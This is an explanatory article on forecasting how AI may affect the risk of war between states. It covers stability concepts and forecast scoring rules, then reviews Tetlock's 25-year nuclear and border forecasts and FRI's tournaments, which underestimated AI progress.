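# Forecasting the long-run effects of AI on international stability

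## What is being forecast and how forecasts are scored

Forecasts of the effect of artificial intelligence (AI) on international stability are estimates of how AI will change the risk of war between states over the next ten to thirty years. Governments want these estimates because the submarines and missiles they order now will stay in service for decades. A long-run forecast is one about events ten or more years away.

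The estimates vary widely. Some writers expect even a small lead in AI to give one country a decisive advantage over its rivals, while others treat AI as an ordinary technology whose effects will arrive gradually. Much of this gap comes from disagreement about the capability trajectory, meaning how fast, how far and how evenly the abilities of AI systems grow. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, drew on interviews with senior national security figures, none of whom expressed confidence that they could predict the outcome.

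### Three kinds of stability

International stability means that major war between states is unlikely and disputes do not readily escalate. It can hold even when governments fall and alliances shift, and it concerns all states, with or without nuclear weapons.

Strategic stability is a narrower concept. It holds when no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first or to race for an advantage. It depends heavily on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. If a state knows that its rival's hidden missiles would survive an attack and be used to retaliate, it gains nothing by attacking first. The rival also has no reason to launch early to avoid losing its missiles. A technology that made hidden missiles easy to find would weaken both reasons for restraint.

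Crisis stability is the absence of pressure to strike first once a confrontation has begun. Two states can seem secure in ordinary times and still lack it. Suppose a country runs its nuclear and conventional forces through the same communications network. This hardly matters in peacetime, but in a conventional war, an enemy attack on the network could cut the country's leaders off from their nuclear weapons, and they might feel pressure to use those weapons while they still could.

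Scholars and governments do not agree on how to define any of these terms. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, defines strategic stability to include crisis stability, meaning that neither side feels pressure to strike first "even in the midst of a crisis". Under that definition, war can happen only if one side deliberately chooses it. The article concedes that the concept is much clearer in the abstract than in specific cases. Pruet and colleagues report that "international security" also has no agreed definition, and they deliberately use a broad one. In November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States committed to "maintaining strategic stability", but their declaration, published in full by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not define the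 term.

Two forecasters who expect the same events can make opposite forecasts about strategic stability if they define it differently. For example, a state that doubles its force of hidden missiles makes its retaliation more certain, which lowers the pressure to strike first, but it may also push its rivals into an arms race. One forecaster could count that as a gain in stability and the other as a loss.

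Forecasts made in late 2026 start from a weak state of arms control. New START, the last treaty limiting the strategic nuclear arsenals of the United States and Russia, expired in February without a successor. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that Cold War arms control can work among three nuclear "peers", now that China has joined the other two. In November the presidents of the three countries promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), the United States is still not negotiating arms control with either Russia or China. The United States and China have made some progress on AI. In September they agreed to hold regular talks and open a channel for AI incidents, although Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"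 dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US treasury secretary describes a further understanding reached in November that no major military operation should start without a human taking part in the decision.

### Pathways from AI to war

A pathway is a chain of causes leading from a change in AI to a change in the risk of war. Researchers have proposed many, and most of them fall under six headings:

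- Faster military science could produce a sensor or weapon that defeats a country's defences decades before the country had planned to replace them.
- Shorter decision times could lead governments that fear a very rapid defeat to launch on the first warning, or to hand launch authority to local commanders in advance.
- Loss of secrecy could follow if AI systems can work out protected facts, such as the position of a force or the design of a weapon, from information that nobody thought to protect.
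- Cheaper means of harm could put serious cyber, chemical or biological attacks within reach of small states and private groups.
- Shifts in national power could come about if computing capacity turns into a main source of economic and military strength and only a few countries have much of it.
- Information disorder, meaning machine-made falsehood and manipulation on a large scale, could mislead leaders about who had attacked them or turn a population towards war.

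Several of these could also make war less likely, most clearly by giving leaders more time to decide. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that if an AI system recognises a missile launch sooner than a human crew would, a leader has more minutes to find out whether the warning is false. Faster science could also help defenders. Better batteries, for example, would give cheap drones more endurance and make an invasion harder to carry out, though Pruet and colleagues add that the same drones could threaten the forces a country relies on for deterrence.

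The effect of lost secrecy is harder to predict. States that know little about each other tend to fear the worst, which is one reason arms control agreements included measures to let each side see what the other had. But a government that sees its rival clearly may also see that it could win a war. The effects of shifts in national power are just as uncertain. AI may help a country replace scarce imported materials. This makes the country more secure, but it can also upset its neighbours' calculations. Pruet and colleagues give the example of the Haber-Bosch process, a German invention that reduced the need for natural saltpetre in making explosives and slowly destabilised the existing pattern of alliances and power.

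Information disorder and cheaper means of harm have no comparable benefit for peace, though AI may help to detect forgeries and attacks. Information disorder is the least developed of the six in this literature. Pruet and colleagues call AI's effect on human perception and trust central but leave it outside the scope of their paper.

These arguments all rest on plausible mechanisms. Armed forces have barely begun to put modern AI into nuclear systems, so there is little experience to check them against.

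A pathway usually needs several things to happen in turn, which keeps its probability low. For example, a forecaster might give a 50% chance that AI will produce a sensor able to find hidden missiles within thirty years, a 20% chance that a major power will deploy the sensor widely if it exists, and a 10% chance that a war will follow such a deployment. Multiplying the three gives the pathway a 1% chance. Many pathways look minor when calculated this way, but several may combine into a danger that none would produce alone.

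### Forecasts and scenarios

A forecast, in the strict sense, is a probability assigned to an event happening by a stated date, such as a 5% chance that two nuclear-armed states will fight a war with more than 1,000 battle deaths before the end of 2040. "AI will destabilise Asia" is not a forecast in this sense, because no one could show that it was wrong.

In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues apply what forecasters call the clairvoyance test, which requires that a clairvoyant be able to answer a question without asking what any of its words mean. "Stability" fails that test, so forecasters have to replace it with something countable, such as wars above a certain number of deaths, changes to borders, or new nuclear powers. Each replacement leaves out part of what "stability" means. For example, India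 and Pakistan fought for several days in May 2025, with Indian air strikes deep inside Pakistan. A question about armed clashes between nuclear powers would count that conflict, but one about wars with more than 1,000 battle deaths might miss it, even though people who study escalation worry about just this kind of event.

A scenario describes a possible future for use in planning, usually without stating a probability. Pruet and colleagues ask their readers to imagine that by 2030 AI makes one branch of military technology advance ten times faster than before, but they decline to predict whether or when this will happen. Nobody can score such a description, but it is useful if it exposes a plan that would fail. Readers who treat a scenario as a forecast can be misled, because each added detail makes the story more vivid but less probable. The probabilities multiply, as they did in the sensor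 example, where three steps together came to 1%.

### Scoring a forecast

The most common way to score a forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25. A single score is very weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since events with a 10% chance do happen, so researchers average scores over many questions.

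The Brier score has a useful property: forecasters do best by stating what they really believe. Suppose that a forecaster believes the chance of an event is q but announces p. The score she should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on what she announces. The first term is smallest, at zero, when p equals q, so her expected score is worse if she announces more or less confidence than she has.

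The Brier score, which squares the error of a forecast, barely penalizes a forecaster for rounding the probability of a rare disaster down to zero. If she believes that the chance of a nuclear war is 1% and announces 0%, her expected score worsens by only 0.01², or one ten-thousandth. A logarithmic score corrects for this. If she announces a probability p, her score is −ln(p) if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not, where ln is the natural logarithm and lower is better. Like the Brier score, it gives her the best expected score when she reports what she believes, but its penalty for a miss has no upper limit.

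| Probability given to an event that then happens | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.01% | 1.00 | 9.21 |

When an event happens, a forecast of 0.01% gets almost the same Brier score as a forecast of 1%, but twice the logarithmic penalty. The Brier scores remain close when averaged over many questions. Suppose two forecasters answer a hundred questions about possible catastrophes, one of which occurs. A forecaster who said 1% each time has an average Brier score of 0.0099, and one who said 0.01% each time has 0.0100. Their average logarithmic scores are 0.056 and 0.092. The two forecasters gave very different advice to a government deciding how much to spend on preventing the catastrophe, and only the logarithmic score shows this clearly. But a single forecast of 0% for an event that then happens earns an infinite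 logarithmic penalty, which makes the forecaster's average infinite however good their other forecasts were.

No scoring rule can make up for a lack of outcomes. Major wars are rare, and a question about 2050 can't be resolved until then. Forecasters therefore rely on base rates, meaning how often a given kind of event has happened in comparable cases. This works fairly well for border changes because there have been many of them. It is not obvious which cases would be comparable to the arrival of highly capable AI in a world of nuclear powers.

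### How risk accumulates

Long-run questions usually concern cumulative risk, the chance that an event happens at least once within a stated period. If the chance in any one year is f, the chance of getting through that year without the event is 1 − f, and the chance of getting through T years is (1 − f) multiplied by itself T times. The cumulative risk is what remains:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

If the chance of nuclear war is 1% each year, the chance of at least one nuclear war in a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63.4%. Tetlock and colleagues use this example but stress that they do not claim 1% is the right figure. They contrast this calculation with adding the yearly risks, which gives 100%, and averaging them, which gives 1%. Adding is more accurate over shorter periods. It gives 10% over ten years and 30% over thirty, while the correct figures are 9.6% and 26%. According to earlier research that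 Tetlock and colleagues cite, people more often underestimate how fast risk accumulates.

The formula assumes that f stays constant and that each year's outcome is independent of the others. AI makes both assumptions doubtful. If the yearly risk were 1% in the first decade, 2% in the second and 4% in the third, the thirty-year risk would be about 51%, instead of the 26% implied by a constant 1%.

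Uncertainty about the capability trajectory also makes the years dependent, though less obviously. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to make the world safe, with no yearly risk, or dangerous, with a yearly risk of 2%. Her average risk is 1% a year, which would compound to 63.4% over a century if the years were independent. But her actual figure for the century is half of 1 − 0.98^100, or about 43%. The years are not independent for her because each quiet year would be evidence that she lives in the safe world, so compounding her average would overstate the danger.

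## Twenty-five-year forecasts of nuclear spread and border change

In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked people who study world politics which countries would acquire nuclear weapons over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked them which borders would change. The last forecast period ended in 2022, and Tetlock and colleagues then scored the forecasts. Their study is some of the best evidence on whether anyone can forecast international security over the periods that matter for AI.

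### Why older forecasts teach little

In 2019, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, looked for evidence of how accurate long-range forecasts had been. He found little he could use, although people have published such forecasts for decades.

Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which leaves open whether a machine that can only pass IQ tests would count. Exact forecasts could also be hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 or older in 2000 at about 232 million, but the two sources that could settle the question gave substantially different figures, and one counted only people aged 15 or older.

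Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Someone whose predictions come true half the time did well if they claimed 50% confidence but badly if they claimed 90%. Most exercises had no simple rule to compare the forecasts against, such as extending the past trend, so many correct answers might only mean that the questions were easy. Often nobody had planned to check the results, which gave forecasters little reason to try hard.

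Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of old forecasts, but advised readers not to draw major conclusions from it. Among other flaws, the study treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. He thought Tetlock's project came closest to avoiding these problems, but most of its 25-year forecasts were still unresolved in 2019.

### How the study worked

Tetlock and colleagues chose questions about what they call slow-motion variables, which are conditions that change in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years. They wanted to avoid questions that are impossible to answer, such as who will be the American president in 25 years, and questions that are too easy, such as whether Iceland will build a nuclear bomb. They compare the task to that of a structural engineer, who cannot say when a house will slide down a hill but can estimate how the risk depends on the slope, soil and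 foundation depth.

Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The nuclear questions were whether a country would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons and back this up with at least one verifiable test explosion. Each round covered 21 candidates, mostly countries that had a weapons programme, had given one up, or could plausibly start one. For five of the 42 questions, this happened within 25 years, a base rate of 12%. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea count twice because they were candidates in both rounds.

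The 40 border questions covered secessions as well as boundary changes between states. Nine of the 40 events (23%) happened, including the break-up of Sudan and the change to the Russia-Ukraine border.

Participants spent about a minute on each country and were promised anonymity. Four people in 1988 and eleven in 1997 counted as experts on nuclear proliferation because they had worked or written on it. Nine people in 1997 counted as experts on borders. The study compares each group of experts with the other participants, who were highly educated generalists.

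### Who forecast well

The proliferation experts had an average Brier score of 0.034, against 0.057 for the generalists (lower is better). On borders, the experts scored 0.097 and the generalists 0.092, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

| Questions | Years ahead | Experts | Generalists | Always forecasting the base rate | Always forecasting no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
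| Nuclear status | 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear status | 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

The base-rate column is a demanding comparison because it uses the observed frequency of change, which the researchers knew only afterwards. The proliferation experts beat it easily at 10 and 25 years, but only matched it at five years, when almost nothing had happened yet.

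Experts were better than generalists at distinguishing countries that would go on to test a nuclear weapon from those that would not. In forecasts over 25 years, experts gave the first group an average probability of 72% and the second 9%, while generalists gave them 52% and 13%. When experts put a nuclear question above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists.

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023), a reply to commentators, breaks the forecasts down by country. Experts gave Taiwan a 1% chance and Saudi Arabia 6%, while generalists gave them 7% and 14%. But experts also gave Iran 52%, slightly more than generalists did, and Iran had not tested a weapon by 2022.

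The political scientist Etel Solingen, one of the commentators, suspects that the generalists relied too much on the theory that states with dangerous neighbours and enough technology will eventually build a nuclear bomb, because no world government protects them. In 1963 John F. Kennedy projected 25 or more nuclear states, but by 2023 there were nine. She thinks the experts also considered domestic politics, sanctions and the threat of military force, all of which discouraged or prevented states from building a bomb.

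### How accuracy declined with distance

Forecasts got worse the further ahead people looked, and the error grew about 2.5 times as fast on borders as on nuclear status. Tetlock and colleagues also measured how well people told cases apart, using the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a case where the event happened than to one where it did not. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. On nuclear status, proliferation experts scored 0.98 at five years and 0.97 at 25, while generalists fell from 0.93 to 0.89. Scores on borders fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

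Daniel Treisman, another commentator, attributes the contrast to what he calls causal regularity. Building a nuclear weapon requires a few technical and political conditions that are much the same everywhere, whereas borders move for many reasons that differ from case to case. Treisman argues that expertise helps most when causes are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone already sees them. Poast, in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* (2023), adds that people without technical knowledge tend to overestimate how easy it is to build a nuclear weapon. The border result also agrees with fp21's review of forecasting research, *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, which reports that regional specialists did no better than others on questions about their region.

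Averaging many people's forecasts improved accuracy, and the improvement was largest at 25 years. Suppose two forecasters assign probabilities of 20% and 60% to an event that does not happen. Their Brier scores are 0.04 and 0.36, which average 0.20, but their average forecast of 40% scores 0.16. If the event does happen, their scores average 0.40, and the 40% forecast scores 0.36. The improvement is 0.04 in both cases and equals the variance of the two forecasts, so averaging helps most when forecasters disagree most.

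Tetlock and colleagues also tried a more elaborate method for combining forecasts, which starts from the base rate and estimates how much separate information each forecaster has. It did best at 5 and 10 years, but simple averaging did slightly better at 25. They suggest that forecasters still had useful private knowledge at 5 and 10 years, while their disagreements at 25 years were mostly random error.

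### How people judged cumulative risk

Each participant had answered the same question for three periods, so Tetlock and colleagues could check whether the answers were consistent. They calculated what each five-year forecast implied for 10 and 25 years if the risk stayed constant. For example, a 20% chance over five years becomes 36% over 10 years and 67% over 25.

People's answers differed by an average of 8 percentage points from these figures and 10 points from the figures simple adding would give, so people were closer to the correct method. But most of those who started at 10% or higher did not raise their estimates enough for the longer periods. Tetlock and colleagues think they were anchored to their first number. The proliferation experts came closest to the calculated figures.

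Some of this shortfall may have been reasonable, since compounding an average risk overstates the long-run risk when a forecaster is unsure what a country's leaders want. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that they want a bomb, and a 40% chance of a test in any five-year period if they do, her five-year forecast is 20%. Her 25-year forecast should be 46%, rather than the 67% she would get by compounding 20% over five periods.

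Mistakes can also cancel out. A forecaster whose short-term estimate is too high, and who barely adjusts it for longer periods, may end up near the right answer for 25 years. A good long-range score therefore does not prove that the reasoning was sound.

### The forecasts of nuclear war

In 1997 Tetlock also asked forecasters to estimate the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The proliferation experts gave an average of 5% for the next ten years and 11% for the next 25, while the generalists gave 13% and 18%. For longer periods the two groups almost agreed, at about 30% over 50 years and 40% over 100. People who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile gave higher estimates than those who thought it was robust.

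Nobody used a nuclear weapon, so the experts scored better. Tetlock and colleagues then calculated what the scores would have been if a war had occurred. The table averages the 10-year and 25-year forecasts.

| Outcome | Brier score, experts | Brier score, generalists | Logarithmic score, experts | Logarithmic score, generalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear war by 2022 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
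| War between 1997 and 2007 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 3.21 | 2.63 |
| War between 2007 and 2022 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 1.45 | 1.29 |

A war in either period would have reversed the ranking, because the experts thought war less likely than everyone else did. A single outcome is also weak evidence of which group was right. Even if the true risk of nuclear war had been 5% a year, the world would have had a 28% chance of getting through those 25 years without one.

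### How much weight the results can bear

The study's samples were very small. For some of the 1988 questions, only three experts answered. Three countries account for every change in nuclear status, and the researchers scored each of them over several overlapping periods, so the study's 42 questions amount to far fewer than 42 independent tests.

The experts would still have led the generalists if some events had turned out differently. If Iran had become a nuclear power, the experts' lead would have grown slightly, because they had given this outcome a higher probability than the generalists had. If nuclear weapons had also spread to Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya, the experts' lead would have narrowed.

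The response scale is a more serious problem for anyone interested in rare disasters. Participants could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and Tetlock told them to round down to zero if their estimate was closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of answers were zero. Someone who saw a 4% risk gave the same answer as someone who saw none. Before calculating logarithmic scores, the researchers had to replace each zero with 1% to avoid infinite penalties.

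The period was also fairly calm and may be a poor guide to the coming decades. According to NPR's *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows* (2026), researchers at Uppsala University counted eight direct conflicts between states in 2025, twice as many as in 2024 and the most since their records began in 1946.

### Sceptics and meliorists

Tetlock and colleagues present their study as a contest between radical sceptics, who think that forecasting world politics decades ahead is futile, and moderate meliorists, who think that it is possible on some subjects and that people can get better at it.

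The sceptics argue that tiny differences in starting conditions can change the course of history, and that nobody can measure those differences well enough to predict how. Feedback may then reverse a change or amplify it, and forecasters cannot tell which will happen. Each change also affects which choices are available later, an effect known as path dependence.

Even famous successes, such as John Maynard Keynes's 1919 warning that the Treaty of Versailles would put Europe in danger, look weaker in this light. Tetlock and colleagues concede in their reply that the rise of the Nazi Party and the policy of appeasement depended on events that no one could have foreseen at the time. A sceptic can say that the proliferation experts happened to hold beliefs that suited the next 25 years.

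Nassim Taleb, known for his work on rare and extreme events, and his co-authors make a related objection to short-range forecasting tournaments. They argue that success on ordinary questions is no evidence that someone can forecast extreme events, which do most of the damage. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, illustrate the objection with a climate example. Predicting next year's warming 10% more accurately is of little use if the forecaster misses a 1-in-10,000 chance of a sudden 3-degree jump.

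Meliorists reply that feedback often keeps things as they are. Sanctions and alliances, for example, have discouraged many states from building nuclear weapons. While such arrangements last, someone who understands them can forecast well.

In economics, Lunsford and West's *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2024) tested statistical models on 136 data series from up to 18 countries. It found that forecasts up to 25 years ahead could be well calibrated, meaning that their stated ranges contained the outcome about as often as they should, but forecasts 50 years ahead could not.

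The meliorists' best argument against Taleb is that nobody can avoid judging probabilities. A government can't prepare for every imaginable catastrophe, so it has to decide which ones are too unlikely to prepare for. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers warn that without such judgments, anyone with a frightening enough story could block genetically modified crops or a particle accelerator. They also admit that their methods for improving forecasts probably help less as events become rarer, and that no one knows at what point the methods stop helping.

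The 25-year data can't settle the dispute because each side can explain away the results it dislikes. Sceptics can treat the nuclear result as a lucky exception on hand-picked questions. Meliorists can blame the border result on rushed answers, though the proliferation experts also rushed and still did well. A better defence is Treisman's point that the causes of border change are less regular.

Neither the sceptics nor the meliorists said beforehand what result would change their minds. Tetlock and colleagues propose that both sides bet on future studies. If sceptics gave a 10% chance that experts would have a clear lead beyond 25 years and meliorists gave 50%, finding such a lead would multiply the odds that the meliorists are right by five.

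### Whether AI resembles a slow variable

AI's effects on international stability are harder to forecast than nuclear proliferation for several reasons, the most obvious being the lack of a base rate. Even for proliferation, the 12% figure depended on which countries the researchers included, and it would have been close to zero if they had included every state. For AI, a forecaster could estimate a base rate from earlier military technologies, but the estimate would depend heavily on which ones she chose.

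The participants in 1988 received a list of 21 countries that might acquire nuclear weapons, and every country that later tested one was on it. Nobody can be confident that a similar list of the ways AI might start or prevent a war is complete.

The lack of a settled causal theory may matter most. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that four questions could capture much of what the proliferation experts knew:

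- Does the country have an active weapons programme?
- Does it believe that its existence is under threat?
- Could alliances or treaties reassure it?
- Could sanctions, military strikes or offers of aid make it stop?

The risk is high if the first two answers are yes and the last two are no. No one has a comparable checklist for AI. Researchers still disagree about whether better surveillance would calm rival states or tempt one of them to attack. In Treisman's terms, AI's effects may be too irregular for expertise to help much for now. The argument that every state will race to build military AI because its rivals might has the same form as the theory that misled generalists into expecting 25 nuclear powers.

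Civil war may be a closer comparison than proliferation. In *Predicting Armed Conflict, 2010–2050*, researchers at the Peace Research Institute Oslo used poverty, population, education and past conflict to estimate the risk of civil war in every country. They expected the share of countries with internal conflict to fall from about 15% in 2009 to 7% in 2050.

*Can We Predict Civil War?* (Nygård, Hegre and Landsverk, 2021) checked the forecasts against events up to 2018. If any probability of 30% or more counts as a prediction of war, the model correctly predicted nearly 70% of the wars, with a false-positive rate of 3.5%. It was much better at predicting which countries would have wars than when. It also missed the wars in Libya and Syria that followed the Arab Spring, because it had no variable for political upheavals of that kind. A model of war between states that relies on data from before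 advanced AI could fail for the same reason.

Some of the conditions that AI will act on, such as the number of nuclear powers, change slowly, and forecasters can estimate these separately. They can then make conditional forecasts, which Poast thinks are more useful than a plain yes or no. His example is John Mearsheimer's 1990 prediction that Europe would return to large-scale war if NATO dissolved. NATO expanded instead, so the prediction was never tested, though Poast calls it "quite accurate".

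Conditional forecasts can still show where people disagree. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two forecasters in 1997 who both give an 18% chance that North Korea will have nuclear weapons within ten years. One thinks the regime has only a 20% chance of surviving but a 90% chance of building a bomb if it does. The other reverses the two figures. They would seem to agree until someone asked about the regime's survival. Two people who give the same probability of an AI-related war may likewise disagree completely about how capable AI will become.

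## The 2022 forecasting tournament that underestimated AI progress

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. FRI asked 169 people to estimate the risks to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and how quickly AI would improve over the next few years. Some short-range questions have since resolved, and most participants had expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did.

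### How the tournament worked

About half of the participants were experts on one of the risks. The others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts on short-range questions. According to FRI's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, both groups went through four stages of forecasting and discussion over four months. The rules rewarded both accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so participants had reason to explain themselves well.

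The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so for distant questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for correctly predicting what other participants will forecast. This gives forecasters a reason to take distant questions seriously, but it measures how well they understand their peers' opinions, which may be wrong.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the experts' median estimate was a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The superforecasters gave 9% and 1%.

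*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% versus 2.13%). But they rated extinction from AI about ten times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons. The two rankings are compatible if a nuclear war would probably leave many survivors.

The organisers hoped that the two groups would converge, since each had knowledge the other lacked and, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes, teams competed for money. But *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views. The experts remained more pessimistic, especially about AI.

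### The forecasts that have resolved

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that occurred. Three were results on benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and QuALITY contains questions about long passages of text. The fourth was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025.

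| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups did badly on the Olympiad question, with Brier scores of 0.84 for the experts and 0.95 for the superforecasters, where 1 is the worst possible. The difference is clearer in their logarithmic scores, which were 2.45 and 3.77 respectively.

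The table is better evidence of one large error than of four separate ones. All four results depended on how fast language models improved in general, so a forecaster who was wrong about that was likely to be wrong about all four. Multiplying the superforecasters' figures gives a chance of about 1 in 30,000 that all four would happen, but that calculation assumes the results were independent.

Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. The superforecasters did worse on AI but better on climate technology, which helps explain the overall tie. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also made the larger overestimate of how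 much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. In both fields the experts expected more change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

The participants did far better than educated members of the public, but individually they failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. Both rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or conditions that change slowly.

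Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median only weakly outperformed the no-change rule and did not beat trend extrapolation. It helped little on AI questions because both groups tended to err in the same direction.

### Whose long-run estimates to trust

FRI hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run estimates deserved more weight. It compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100 and found correlations close to zero, meaning that accurate forecasters were about as worried as inaccurate ones. The accuracy scores therefore give a government almost no help in deciding between a 6% and a 1% estimate of the chance of extinction.

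One reason may be that the resolved questions covered only about three years. Predicting a test score in 2025 has little in common with judging whether governments will keep control of powerful weapons in 2080. The two groups were also almost tied, so there was little difference in skill to relate to anything else.

The error about AI could still matter, because the superforecasters' estimates of risk depended on how quickly AI would progress. They more than quadrupled their estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 when they assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) or similarly transformative AI would exist by 2070. AGI usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. Someone who accepts their judgment of how dangerous AGI would be, but expects it sooner, should estimate a higher risk than they did.

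One of the questions that will resolve in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 FRI started a second project, LEAP, which asks the same people new questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts, who include highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy researchers. FRI also surveys superforecasters and the public. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, so their answers were less rushed than those in Tetlock's 25-year study.

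The panel expects AI to have large effects, but to progress much more slowly than the heads of the leading AI companies expect. The median expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024.

Murphy and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts and how much from each expert's own uncertainty. They asked for a range as well as a best guess. The total variance is the average of the experts' individual variances plus the variance of their means. Suppose one expert expects AI to score 60% on a test and another expects 80%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. The variance within each forecast is 10², or 100. The two means are each 10 points from their average of 70%, so the variance between them is also 100, and each source contributes half of the total.

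The panel's results were close to this example. Across all the questions that allowed experts to express uncertainty, 49% of the variation lay within individual forecasts and 51% between them. A minister who consults one expert will therefore see only about half of the uncertainty in the field, even after writing down everything that expert is unsure of. Choosing a different kind of expert would not help much, because most of the disagreement is within each profession. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave similar forecasts on average.

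Readers can also misunderstand what a panel has forecast. FRI asked what share of panelists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid, and the average answer for "rapid" was 23%. It first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but changed the wording after a critic in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* objected that the experts had not given a probability. The two are different because an expert who was certain that 23% of panelists would choose "rapid" would see no chance that most would.

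The panel has also underestimated AI on at least one short-range question. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. But the set had only 15 problems, of which the model solved 5, so two fewer correct answers would have lowered the score to 20%.

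### A Millennium Prize problem solved early

The panel's forecasts about mathematics show how hard it is to judge a long-run forecast from one early event. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution to each of seven problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians had solved only one by August and September 2025, when FRI asked the panel for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, another. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

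A 60% chance over 15 years equals a constant risk of about 6% a year, since 1 − 0.94^15 is 0.60. The experts' answers imply a rising risk, from about 4% a year until 2030 to nearly 7% a year after that.

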